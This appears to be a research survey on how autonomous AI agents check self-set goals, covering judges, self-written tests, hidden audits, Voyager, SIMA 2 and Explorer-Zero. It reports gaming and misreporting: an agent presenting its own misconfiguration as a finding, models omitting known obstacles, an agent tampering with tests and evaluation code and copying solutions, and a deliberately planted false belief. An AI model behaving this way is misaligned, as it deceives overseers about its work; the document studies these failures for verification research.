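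The agent's own account is particularly weak evidence, because the agent decides what goes into it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A judge could have recognised the mistake from the settings, but might well have believed the finding if it had read only the conclusions. An agent's account may also omit problems. OpenAI's system card for the GPT-6.2 models, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that these models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work.

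### A verdict without the numbers

The measured-outcome evaluator had one more advantage over the others. Besides accepting or rejecting each change, it gave the agent the number of sign-ups the change had gained or lost. The agent might have used these numbers to come up with better ideas, in which case the comparison would have mixed the effect of how changes were judged with the effect of the extra information.

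Park and Choi therefore did three more runs in which the evaluator still used the sign-up count but told the agent only whether it had accepted the change. The average final figure was 110.0, against 113.0 when the agent saw the numbers. The runs ended at 122, 104 and 104 without the numbers and at 130, 117 and 92 with them, so the difference is well within the variation between runs. The share of proposals that failed to raise sign-ups was also similar, at 50% without the numbers and 56% with them.

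Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping good changes and discarding bad ones. This is encouraging for agents that learn from a reward of 0 or 1, since that reward contains no more information than an accept-or-reject verdict. But an agent has little time to learn from numbers in six cycles, and they might be more useful in a longer run.

### How much the experiment can support

This was a pilot with one agent model, one judge model and three runs for each evaluator. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses and thresholds beforehand but did not complete the procedure for freezing them. They also changed the definition of the main error. The draft counted only accepted changes that left sign-ups exactly the same, while the final version also counted those that reduced them. Under the draft definition, every evaluator scored zero on the sign-up task. The new definition is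 more sensible, since accepting a harmful change is worse than accepting a useless one, but it would be more convincing if the researchers had fixed it in advance.

The self-report and strong-judge setups also differ in several ways. The judge was a different, more capable model, and it was given critical instructions and more to read. In the self-report setup, the agent was never asked to look for faults in its own work. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how well careful self-critique would have done, or how much of the judge's advantage came from its being a separate model.

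A bigger worry is that the simulator's design may have made the judge bound to fail. The simulated users respond to only four features, so praise from a customer can't persuade them and only makes the page longer and heavier. A judge that understood real visitors perfectly could therefore be wrong about these ones. Park and Choi reply that the same gap between judgement and measured outcomes exists in reality, and cite research on controlled experiments by Kohavi and colleagues. By some reports, around two thirds of the ideas that experts find plausible fail to improve the intended measure or make it worse. That is a good reason to expect a gap on real websites, but it gives little indication of the gap's size. Park and Choi claim only to show that the gap exists and its direction.

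The simulated users' response is also a single number, the count of sign-ups. When the agent proposed removing a verification step, the judge objected that this would only increase unverified sign-ups. Sign-ups rose by seven, so Park and Choi count this as one of the judge's three wrongful rejections. A business that wanted real customers might agree with the judge. The measured-outcome evaluator was sound for the specified task of increasing sign-ups, but it would also have approved a change that raised the count by adding fake accounts.

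Real sign-ups also arrive late and vary from day to day, whereas the simulator answered at once and without noise. With such noise, a change with no effect would appear to raise sign-ups about half the time, so an evaluator that accepted every rise would accept many false successes. Waiting for more data reduces these errors but slows the agent down. Accepting only improvements also blocks routine maintenance and any plan that must make things worse before making them better.

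### Goals that someone has to measure

Despite these limits, the experiment helps distinguish goals whose success is visible in what the agent produces, such as the number of words on a page, from goals whose success depends on what happens afterwards, such as the number of people who sign up. Anyone with access to the site's records can count sign-ups, so for goals like this a designer gains more by connecting the check to those records than by using a better judge.

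Park and Choi became interested in the problem after an agent worked on a real website for six weeks. The agent judged each cycle by whether it had produced a new way of analysing the situation. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or did not grow. The agent noticed the stagnation, but noticing it could also count as new analysis. When the researchers tied acceptance to outside results, the agent switched from writing analysis to releasing changes in the cycles that followed. This is a single case without a control, but it shows how an agent can keep working for weeks when nobody measures what it achieves.

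The distinction also changes which goals a task filter has to exclude. If CookingWorld had included a guest who could score the meal, "cook something a guest will enjoy" would have been a checkable goal, even without a judge. A filter that admits any measurable goal would accept it, but one that requires success to show in the agent's own output would not.

An agent can be free to choose its method even when its success is measured. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique that would match one from a recent paper the models had not seen. The agents could try any approach, and the researchers compared the resulting performance gains with the gain from the human-made technique. The best attempts reached 15% of that gain.

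Measuring outcomes is difficult for an autotelic agent because the measure has to change with the goal. Park and Choi chose sign-ups and built the simulator before their agent started work, and they note that a measure designed for one service can't simply be moved to another. If the agent had decided for itself to make the site more welcoming to older visitors, the sign-up count would have been almost useless for judging its success, because the simulated users had no ages. The agent or someone else would have had to build another measure.

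## When an agent writes its own tests

An agent that invents a goal could also write the test for it. If the goal concerns the records in a database, the agent can write a short program that reads the database afterwards and returns success or failure. This check is less grounded than it looks. The result comes from running code, but the agent chose what the code checks, and running it can't show whether that choice was wrong.

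### Tasks that carry their own tests

Self-written tests can still be good enough to learn from. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B both to propose tasks and to solve them in four environments, including an online shop and an airline's booking service. The proposer first explores the environment with its tools, then writes an instruction, a test function, an example solution and three failure cases, which are attempts the test function should reject.

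In an example from the researchers' prompt, a customer wants to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one and cancel another order. The test function looks up both orders and checks the replacement item, the payment card and the cancellation. One failure case exchanges the bottle for the wrong item.

A program runs these parts against each other and discards tasks whose parts disagree. Few tasks survive:

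| What the filter requires | Tasks that pass | What the added requirement removes |
|---|---|---|
| The test function runs | 47.7% | Broken code |
| The example solution also passes | 9.5% | Impossible tasks, such as returning an order that doesn't exist |
| The failure cases also fail | 5.2% | Test functions that accept too much |

One of the researchers read 50 of the solver's attempts under each version of the filter and found that requiring a working example solution reduced false rejections but increased false acceptances. A test function that accepts everything also accepts its example solution, so it always passes the filter. Suppose 5 of 100 test functions accept everything, and only 10 of the other 95 come with a solution that works. The filter keeps 15 tasks, and the share with a useless test rises from 5% to a third.

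The failure cases catch such functions. Once the filter used these cases, there were no false acceptances among the 50 attempts, though with a sample that small the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. False rejections remained common, mostly because the instruction left something out. For example, "Help me return one of my latest orders" doesn't identify the order.

After the model trained on 800 of its own tasks, its average success on existing benchmark tasks rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. Other people wrote the benchmark tasks and their checks, so these scores don't depend on the model's own tests. An earlier method, in which the same model judged its own attempts, reached 12.9%. That method also proposed tasks without exploring the environment first, so using tests instead of self-judgment may not explain the whole difference.

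The filter checks only that the parts of a task agree with each other. If the model misinterprets a phrase in its own instruction, it may repeat the error in the test function, the example solution and the failure cases, and the task will then pass the filter.

### The same mistake in the code and the test

In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) deliberately created this problem. They trained a small model to read "at most" as "less than". The model then wrote counting tasks, wrote programs to compute the answers, and trained on its own attempts that matched those answers. In the list 3, 5, 7, 7, four values are at most 7, but a model with this misreading counts two.

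The computed answer contained the misreading in all 1,302 tasks the researchers examined. After three rounds of training, the model answered correctly at most 3% of the time on questions that exposed the error. When the original model, which didn't have the error, wrote the programs instead, accuracy on these questions rose to between 23% and 58%. Chauhan and colleagues point out that Zhou and colleagues' task format has the same weakness, because one model writes both the instruction and the test.

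A second author can't always catch a misreading. When the researchers asked for lists that did not contain the limit, the model often left the limit in the list and reworded the task with clauses such as "the cap value itself does not count". An independent program that follows this wording correctly will give the same answer as one based on the misreading.

The researchers planted this error, so their experiment doesn't show how often models make such mistakes unprompted. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written and asked the models for tests. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written independently of the code detected 25%. Both figures are low partly because the researchers deliberately kept faults that were hard to detect. Step-by-step reasoning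 did not remove the difference. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) even found that reasoning models tended to write more tests that confirmed a bug when they saw the buggy code.

Tests that cover too little may be a more common problem than tests that share the code's mistakes. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined 249 runs in which agents submitted faulty code for engineering simulations. Language-model judges found that the agent's tests covered too little in 73.1% of the runs and shared an error with its code in 28.5%. A run could have both problems. A formal proof could cover every input, provided the specification was right.

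Writing good tests is also a separate skill from writing good code. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs in 87.1% of attempts without running anything, but only 49.9% of its tests accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra scored about 82% on both measures.

Hamdi and colleagues therefore had one of these models write the code and the other test it without seeing the source. They estimated an 88.8% chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed, while no model they tested alone exceeded 78.8%. However, they did not run Fable 5.1 or Astra alone in the same setup, so some of the improvement may come from using different models.

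### Weak tests as rewards

Gaps in tests matter more when a model trains on the results. Random errors tend to average out over many attempts, but a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so training keeps rewarding the same mistake.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared two sets of tests for the same programming problems, one with about three tests per problem and the other with about 105. During training with the smaller set, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the larger one. An audit found that about 48% of these programs were wrong, while the rest had failed because of quirks in the tests. The undeserved rewards did little measurable harm in this short training run.

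A more capable agent may look for ways around the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reviewed an agent's attempts at software repair tasks. The agent tampered with the tests in 3.7% of runs, tampered with the surrounding evaluation code in 8.3%, and fitted its code too closely to visible tests in 30%. These runs passed less often than average, in an environment the team had already hardened. Runs in which the agent retrieved a copy of the solution passed 72% of the time, compared with an average of 60%.

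After the team added a filter for bad tasks and monitored the agent's behaviour, the rate of passes obtained by such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. The team argues that tests capture only a small part of what a user wants, and that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. One response is to let the tests change along with the agent, which requires someone to control the changes.

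### Ten rounds of Breakout

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave an agent control over its own tests. A language model started with a weak program for playing an Atari game and a file of tests for the program. In each of ten rounds, the model read both files and the test results, then rewrote both files. The model's weights never changed.

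The researchers separately measured each program's game score and kept the result from the agent. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the previous action, which the agent didn't know. They averaged each final program's score over 30 complete games.

Seven models played five games. All 35 final programs received at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, but 15 scored lower in the game than a random player. In Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, GPT-5.5 received a perfect 1.00 on its own tests but averaged 7.4 in the game, compared with 30.5 for the human reference and 1.7 for a random player.

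Some agents never found a good program, and others found one but then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while the pass rate on its own tests stayed near 1.00. A model can overwrite a good program without intending to cheat if its tests are based on the same wrong assumptions about the game as its latest program.

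The researchers tried several protections:

- **Stricter tests only** allowed the agent to strengthen its tests but not weaken them.
- **A trivial baseline** required the program to beat a very simple one on a check that the agent wrote.
- **Own tests decide** used the agent's tests to accept or reject each change, and kept the previous program and tests after a rejection.
- **A hidden audit** compared the new and current programs on games the agent never saw. It told the agent only whether it had accepted the change, and a rejection restored both the program and its tests.
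- **A hidden audit with scores** used the same comparison but revealed the audit scores.

The first two protections produced lower averages than no protection for four of the six models. An agent can write harder tests for situations that rarely arise, and beating a trivial program doesn't show that the new program is better than the last one. The table gives the Breakout scores for the other conditions. Each entry is the mean of three runs, plus or minus half the difference between the best and worst, with the self-score in brackets.

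| Model | No protection | Own tests decide | Hidden audit | Hidden audit with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 (0.94) | 6.8 ± 2.2 (1.00) | 14.4 ± 4.2 (0.98) | 14.4 ± 4.2 (1.00) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 (0.91) | 13.4 ± 5.8 (1.00) | 30.0 ± 9.7 (1.00) | 28.0 ± 1.4 (0.81) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 (0.77) | 12.8 ± 9.4 (1.00) | 13.5 ± 8.9 (1.00) | 11.4 ± 10.1 (1.00) |
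| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 (0.99) | 7.6 ± 3.4 (0.99) | 35.1 ± 26.0 (0.86) | 12.7 ± 7.7 (0.93) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 (1.00) | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 (1.00) | 17.5 ± 6.1 (0.43) |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 (1.00) | 7.2 ± 0.2 (1.00) | 15.2 ± 7.6 (1.00) | 8.3 ± 1.3 (1.00) |

The hidden audit raised every model's average score, but scores varied widely between runs. The improvement is clearest for Gemini-3-Flash, whose mean and spread imply that its worst audited run scored at least 17 and its best unprotected run at most 9. For DeepSeek, MiniMax and Doubao, the best unprotected run beat the worst audited one. The runs also vary too much to show whether hiding the audit scores from the agent matters.

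The agents in these conditions did not all propose the same number of changes, so Guo and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with four models and equal numbers of proposals. The average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with decisions based on the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with the hidden audit. All three conditions reached similar peaks, but the unprotected agents lost much of what they had gained.

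This weakens the case for the audit. Most of the benefit seems to come from being able to keep the old program, and agents did nearly as well when they used their own tests to decide when to keep it. However, GPT-5.5 averaged 19.9 here using its own tests to decide, compared with 7.2 in the main experiment, so neither result looks very stable.

### What the hidden audit can miss

If $b$ is the current program's audit score and $c$ the new one's, the audit accepts the change when

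$$c \ge b - \max(\delta_{\min}, \rho|b|),$$

where $\delta_{\min}$ and $\rho$ set how large a drop it tolerates. The tolerance prevents small random differences from blocking useful changes. But the audit compares each program only with its immediate predecessor, so small losses could accumulate. With a tolerance of 5%, ten successive drops of 5% would all pass and leave the program with about 60% of its original score. Comparing each program with the best earlier one as well would prevent this.

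The audit may also favour the wrong program because it uses a limited number of games. In one run it accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, but the score on the researchers' separate evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The audit then rejected all 19 later proposals, so the agent never recovered the better program. An audit also cannot discover a strategy for the agent. In Pong, DeepSeek and MiniMax finished at the lowest possible score with or without it.

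### A limit on the agent's own evidence

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to look for evidence outside the agent's tests. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a rule rejects a change that does no harm, and $\beta$ the probability that it accepts a harmful one. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the probability distributions of everything the agent can see after a harmless change and after a harmful one. Then any rule that uses only this evidence satisfies

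$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-).$$

$\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the evidence has the same distribution in both cases and 1 if it always distinguishes the two cases.

The proof considers a rule that accepts a change when the evidence falls in some set $E$. The rule accepts harmless changes with probability $P_+(E) = 1-\alpha$ and harmful ones with probability $P_-(E) = \beta$. These probabilities differ by at most $\mathrm{TV}$, so $1-\alpha-\beta \le \mathrm{TV}$, which rearranges to the bound.

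Suppose the agent sees only whether its tests pass, and they pass after 95% of harmless changes and 90% of harmful ones. The total variation distance between the two cases is 0.05, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.95, however carefully the agent reasons about the results. If it accepts only the changes that pass, it rejects 5% of harmless changes ($\alpha=0.05$) and accepts 90% of harmful ones ($\beta=0.90$). If it rejects everything, $\beta$ falls to 0 but $\alpha$ rises to 1.

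Now suppose a hidden audit passes 90% of harmless changes and 20% of harmful ones. Following its verdict means rejecting 10% of harmless changes ($\alpha=0.10$) and accepting 20% of harmful ones ($\beta=0.20$), for a total of only 0.30. The audit helps because its results differ more between harmless and harmful changes. An audit that measured something irrelevant wouldn't help, even if it were outside the agent's control.

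The bound doesn't establish how similar the evidence is in practice, or that an agent is limited to the evidence it already has. If the agent can inspect the results of its work more thoroughly, it may be able to tell good changes from bad ones without an outside verdict.

### Improving the evaluator without outside feedback

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries this with two roles, an Actor that does the task and an Evaluator that checks it. The same model plays both roles, and its weights stay fixed. Only each role's harness changes, meaning its instructions, checklists and reusable procedures.

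The Evaluator uses tools to open files and query the state of applications. In one task, the Actor failed to read a spreadsheet of press contacts and sent no emails. The Evaluator found another way to open the spreadsheet. The method turned this discovery into an instruction for the Actor and a new check for the Evaluator, and the next attempt succeeded.

The system works on each task for three rounds, making two attempts per round. It replaces the Evaluator's harness only if a reviewer prefers the new harness's findings on the same attempts, regardless of the order in which they appear. It replaces the Actor's harness only if the new harness produced the selected output and that output won two strict comparisons. A better Evaluator can therefore choose an earlier attempt without approving a bad change to the Actor.

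The results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 are averages over three runs. AutomationBench contains office workflows, and the banking tasks involve conversations with customers. GDPval contains professional documents, which the researchers scored against a list of criteria.

| Method | AutomationBench | Banking | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% | 70.8% |
| Best competing method without outside feedback | 33.7% | 45.4% | 80.1% |
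| Verify by Doing | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| A method that uses the benchmark's scores | 42.6% | 56.4% | 83.6% |

Part of the improvement comes from better judging. Lin and colleagues had different Evaluators choose from the same six outputs for each AutomationBench task. The initial Evaluator chose a successful output for 31.2% of tasks, and the improved one did so for 35.8%. When they ran the full method, keeping the Evaluator's harness fixed lowered the result from 37.0% to 35.4%, and preventing new inspections lowered it to 34.3%.

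The system also rejected 89.3% of the changes to the Actor that made its output worse. A system that rejected everything would score 100% on that measure, but this one accepted some changes, and 78% of the accepted changes that made a measurable difference were improvements.

Outside feedback still helped. The method in the table's last row scored 31.8% on AutomationBench without access to the benchmark's scores, and access raised its result by 10.8 percentage points. Verify by Doing gained about half as much over the same starting point.

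This evidence shows that an agent can improve its own evaluation, which is consistent with the bound. The Evaluator gained new information by inspecting files and applications instead of relying only on the Actor's account. But it could still misread what it found. In one finance task, it mistook the time a file was saved for the report's date and replaced a correct output with a wrong one.

The tasks, the reviewer's instructions and the rules for accepting changes also stayed fixed. The Evaluator could learn new ways to check whether the Actor met a requirement, but it couldn't replace the requirement with an easier one. The Atari agents could do this when they rewrote their tests. The experiment lasted only three rounds per task and needed environments that the researchers could reset, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would continue in a longer run.

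*Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses a different safeguard. It tests candidate checking programs on pairs of responses, each made up of an original and a copy edited to remove some desirable property. A good program should rank the original higher. These pairs resemble the failure cases of Zhou and colleagues, and they too are useful only if they cover the right properties.

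### Who writes the audit for a new goal?

The hidden audit in Breakout was easy to specify because the game already keeps a score. Suppose an agent decides instead to carve a face into the wall of bricks. It would have to leave many bricks standing, so an audit based on the game's score could reject every program that succeeded. The agent could write a new audit that recognises a face, but it would have to decide for itself what counts as a face.

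## Checks against the state of a world: Voyager, SIMA 2 and Explorer-Zero

Breakout gives no points for carving a face into its wall, but the game records which bricks are still standing. A designer could use such a record to check goals that no score covers, instead of leaving the agent to write its own test. Voyager, SIMA 2 and Explorer-Zero all judge success using a record of the world. Voyager gives a language model a written summary of the game's state, and SIMA 2 gives one a video of the attempt. In both, the model decides whether the agent succeeded. Explorer-Zero uses a program to compare the state the agent reached with a saved one, so it is the only one of the three with a fully grounded check.

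### A critic that reads the inventory

Voyager plays Minecraft, a game with no final goal in which players gather materials, craft tools and build. In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) ran it on GPT-4 without changing the model's weights. GPT-4 uses one prompt, the curriculum, to propose the next task. This prompt includes the player's inventory, surroundings and health, lists of completed and failed tasks, and instructions to discover as many different things as possible. GPT-4 uses a second prompt to write a JavaScript program that controls the player. After the program runs, GPT-4 uses a third prompt, the critic, to decide whether the player has done the task.

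If a program fails the critic's check, the critic outputs an explanation of what is missing and Voyager rewrites the program, for up to four rounds in all. When a program passes, Voyager stores it in a skill library and can reuse it in later programs.

The critic, a separate judge, receives only the task, some general advice about it and a summary of the player's state afterwards. It doesn't receive the program or the agent's account of what happened. In one worked example from its instructions, a player has to mine three logs. The inventory holds two oak logs and two spruce logs, so the task counts as done.

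This is better evidence than the agent's own report, but it describes only the end of the attempt. In other examples, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the player has killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar counts as proof that the player has eaten. A player who was already carrying rotten flesh from an earlier fight, or who wasn't hungry to begin with, could pass without doing the task. Comparing the state before and after would catch both mistakes. Wang and colleagues mention the opposite error, in which the critic didn't recognise spider string as a sign that the player had beaten a spider, but they don't give an error rate.

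Voyager collected 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. When Wang and colleagues removed the critic, the number of items fell by 73%. The items were in the player's inventory regardless of the critic's verdict, so this is a real loss. But besides accepting or rejecting programs, the critic gives advice and signals when Voyager should move on. Without it, Voyager spent all four rounds on every task, even if the first program had worked, so 160 rounds were enough for only 40 tasks. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 73% came from lost time or lost advice, and how much from not knowing which programs worked.

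### Goals missing from the summary

The curriculum's instructions tell GPT-4 to avoid tasks that the critic couldn't verify from the player's status, such as placing four torches or digging a hole of a certain size. They then rule out all placing, building, planting and trading. These instructions filter out a large part of the game.

Voyager's filter excluded goals whose results Minecraft did record, because the critic wasn't given the information needed to check them. The game stores the type of every block, and Voyager's programs could look up the block at any position, so a few lines of code could have counted the torches in an area. But the critic's summary listed only the types of block nearby, without numbers or positions, so it might show that there were torches but not that there were four.

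People could make up for this. When a person took over as critic and commented on what the screen showed, Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, which leads to another part of the game.

Smyth and Suglia (2025), in *VoyagerVision*, gave the system images instead. They switched to GPT-4o, which accepts images, and added a screenshot from the player's viewpoint to all three prompts. They also changed the prompts to encourage building, which had been banned. They asked for five structures, ten times each, and inspected every result by hand. The critic reported 20 successes in the 50 attempts, and 18 of them were real.

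Both mistakes involved the pyramid, the structure with the most blocks. The critic accepted four pyramids, but only two were correct. A correct pyramid has three square tiers of 36, 16 and 4 blocks, and a single screenshot from the ground can't show all 56. Smyth and Suglia note that the agent sometimes chose a poor viewpoint. Two errors are too few to establish a pattern, but a judge that relies on one view will probably do worse as structures get bigger. A program could look up every block, but someone would have to write a new program for each structure.

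When VoyagerVision chose its own tasks, it completed an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 rounds. The structures were about as simple as those in the tests. The result is modest, but the original Voyager could not pursue such goals without a person's help.

### Scoring a video of the attempt

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, is a version of the company's Gemini model that plays three-dimensional games. It sees only the images on the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team first trained it on recordings of human play and on tasks with programmed checks (*SIMA 2*, 2025). In a new game, it can then learn from tasks and scores that other Gemini models supply. Google DeepMind (2025) describes this stage as self-directed play that needs no further human data, and says the resulting experience can train the next version of the agent.

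One Gemini model, the task setter, follows the game and proposes an instruction that SIMA 2 can probably carry out from where it is. After SIMA 2 makes an attempt, another Gemini model scores it from 0 to 100, using the instruction and a video of the attempt. The scoring rubric rewards completing the task and penalises unnecessary actions, and a score of 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts. The task setter can also use the scores to set more practice in weak skills, as it did when SIMA 2 struggled with an unfamiliar crafting menu.

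This check works wherever there is a picture, even when a program can't read the world's internal state. Most commercial games don't give outside programs that access. Genie 3, a model that generates explorable worlds from a description or an image, has no hand-written game code to record whether a player has completed a task, such as SIMA 2's task of finding the lollipop in a sweet shop. After SIMA 2 practised in generated city scenes, its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the tasks in natural scenes where it had not practised.

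There is less evidence that the scores are right. The team adjusted the rubric until the scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts, but used only a small set of attempts and did not report how often the judge accepted failures. In ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on, SIMA 2 at first passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training, it passed them all and scored higher on average than experienced human players. However, these scores came from the same kind of Gemini judge that had supplied the training reward. They would also have risen if the agent had partly learned to make attempts look successful to Gemini. The improvement in natural scenes doesn't rule this out, because Gemini scored those attempts too.

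The best evidence comes from a test that doesn't depend on Gemini's scores. People gave the trained agent instructions for advancing through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of things a player must make to progress. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The training evidently taught it real skills, but the test doesn't show how many of Gemini's scores were wrong.

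The team had two methods that could have shown how much of the rise in Gemini's scores was genuine. To compare SIMA 2 with its predecessor in ASKA, they used programs that detect success from text on the screen. In other games, where they couldn't easily write such a program, they asked five people to rate each video.

### Tasks built from what the proposer has done

Voyager and SIMA 2 choose a task before anyone knows whether the agent can do it. Voyager's curriculum sometimes asked for a copper sword, which did not exist in the game. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, reverse the order, so the proposer acts first and writes the final task afterwards. In one of their examples from ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, the method works like this:

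1. The proposer starts without a task and explores. It opens a cabinet and takes out a plate.
2. Once it has settled on something to do, it starts doing it. It cools the plate in the fridge and records "Cool a plate" as a subtask. A program saves the state of the house.
3. It puts the plate back in the cabinet and submits the task "Cool a plate and put it in a cabinet." The program saves this state as the reference outcome.
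4. A task filter discards proposals that have no final description, that repeat a subtask, or that name objects or apps which never appeared while the proposer was acting.
5. The program resets the house and gives the solver only the description of the task. Afterwards it compares the changes the solver made with the changes the proposer made. Any plate will do, because the comparison ignores which of several similar objects the solver used.

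No model judges the result. The reference outcome is also known to be achievable, because the proposer has just reached it. Hindsight relabeling by a program has the same advantage, but here the solver has to reach the outcome from the beginning without seeing how the proposer did it.

If the solver reaches the reference outcome, it earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it earns partial credit:

$$R = \frac{\text{subtask states reached}}{K},$$

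where $K$ is the number of subtasks, or nothing if there are none. The solver can reach the subtask states in any order.

Partial credit helps with hard tasks, where a whole group of attempts may fail. A solver that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in a group about 85% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% would take at least 299 attempts at each task. With partial credit, some failures earn more than others, so training can still reinforce the better ones.

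However, a failed attempt can earn as much as a success under this rule if it completes every subtask, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The plate task has only one subtask, so a solver that cools the plate but never puts it away earns $1/1$, the full reward. The comparison of states is correct in such cases, but the reward is too high. Dividing by $K+1$ would prevent this.

The proposer learns too. To estimate the solve rate $\hat p$, the current solver makes eight attempts at each proposed task, and the proposer earns

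$$1 - |2\hat p - 1|,$$

which is highest when half the attempts succeed. It also earns 0.3 for each subtask and 0.3 for each different kind of action it used. These bonuses could encourage padding, but Liu and colleagues found little sign of it. With the subtask bonus, the proposer's runs were about as long as without it, and a larger share of the steps contributed to the final task.

### How much acting first helps

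Liu and colleagues tested the method in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (a text game about simple experiments) and AppWorld (simulated apps for shopping, music, payments and similar jobs). The figures are success rates under each benchmark's own checks, so they don't depend on the outcomes the proposer recorded. They used a 4-billion-parameter model in the first two environments and a 30-billion-parameter model in AppWorld.

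| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| Self-written tests, after Zhou and colleagues | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

Explorer-Zero did better than self-written tests in all three environments and came within three points of human-written tasks in AppWorld, where preparing the data took people five months. Combining Explorer-Zero with human-written tasks worked best, although the combined runs trained for longer. People still gave the proposer some guidance. In ScienceWorld, for example, they told it that every task concerns one main object and how to word a task.

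The researchers also tried a proposer that wrote tasks from a description of the environment without acting in it. These tasks had no reference outcome, so the solver was rewarded for reaching the state that its own attempts reached most often. This self-consistency reward does not check whether that state is right. The comparison therefore changes both how tasks are made and how success is checked.

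Another of their baselines helps separate the two. Their version of R-Zero, an earlier self-play method, also uses the solver's most common outcome, but its proposer does act first.

| How the proposer works | Reference outcome | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't act | Solver's most common | 59.3% | 4.8% | 29.5% |
| Acts first (R-Zero) | Solver's most common | 24.3% | 24.8% | 47.3% |
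| Acts first | Recorded by the proposer | 65.7% | 24.7% | 45.8% |
| Acts first and records subtasks | Recorded by the proposer | 84.3% | 42.9% | 59.7% |

In ScienceWorld and AppWorld, acting first made a large difference, but replacing the most common outcome with a recorded one made almost none. Training in ScienceWorld without acting first left the model slightly worse than no training. A grounded check seems to help little there until the tasks are sensible.

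In ALFWorld, by contrast, the recorded outcome appears to matter a great deal. R-Zero reached only 24.3% there, although Liu and colleagues tested it on a different set of tasks from the one used for the other rows. It isn't clear why the environments differ. The solver started out even weaker in ScienceWorld, so the most common outcome should have been less reliable there.

Recording subtasks added another 14 to 19 points in each environment. This could be because partial credit helps the solver or because the subtask bonus leads to better tasks, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

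### One recorded outcome

Saving an outcome makes a goal easy to check but can also make it narrower. In one AppWorld run, the proposer looked through a user's favourite songs, created a playlist called "Evening Reflections: Melancholic Melodies", and added four songs. One of its subtasks was to add relevant songs based on the user's taste and on emotional themes. The final task, however, has to name the four songs, because a solver that chose four other melancholy songs would end up in a different state and fail. The solver therefore no longer has to judge which songs suit the user.

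If the description leaves out a detail, the check can reject work that does what the task asks. In another run, the proposer added a reminder to the Inbox project of a to-do app but didn't mention the Inbox in the final task. A solver that put the same reminder in another project would follow the instruction but apparently fail to match the saved state. Zhou and colleagues' tasks had the same weakness.

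The check also can't use anything the environment doesn't record, such as whether anyone enjoys the playlist. In the run with the reminder, the proposer had also emptied the user's shopping cart. Liu and colleagues point out that their check measures whether the solver completed a task, not whether the task was safe or appropriate.

Explorer-Zero needs an environment that a program can reset and whose state it can save and compare. That is possible in a simulator but not on the live web, where a program can't always undo a purchase or a sent message. SIMA 2's judge needs only a video, so it could score attempts in places where Explorer-Zero couldn't run.

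### Goals the proposer has never reached

Explorer-Zero builds tasks from runs the proposer has already completed, which avoids impossible tasks but also rules out achievable goals the proposer hasn't yet reached. Voyager's curriculum could propose diamond tools before the agent had ever made one, and the agent succeeded in one of three runs. However, the curriculum also proposed an impossible task, crafting a copper sword.

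The solver can still learn more than the proposer already knows, because the proposer may come across an outcome by chance and describe it afterwards, while the solver has to bring it about on purpose. As the solver improves, old tasks become too easy to give the proposer much reward, so the reward favours looking for harder ones.

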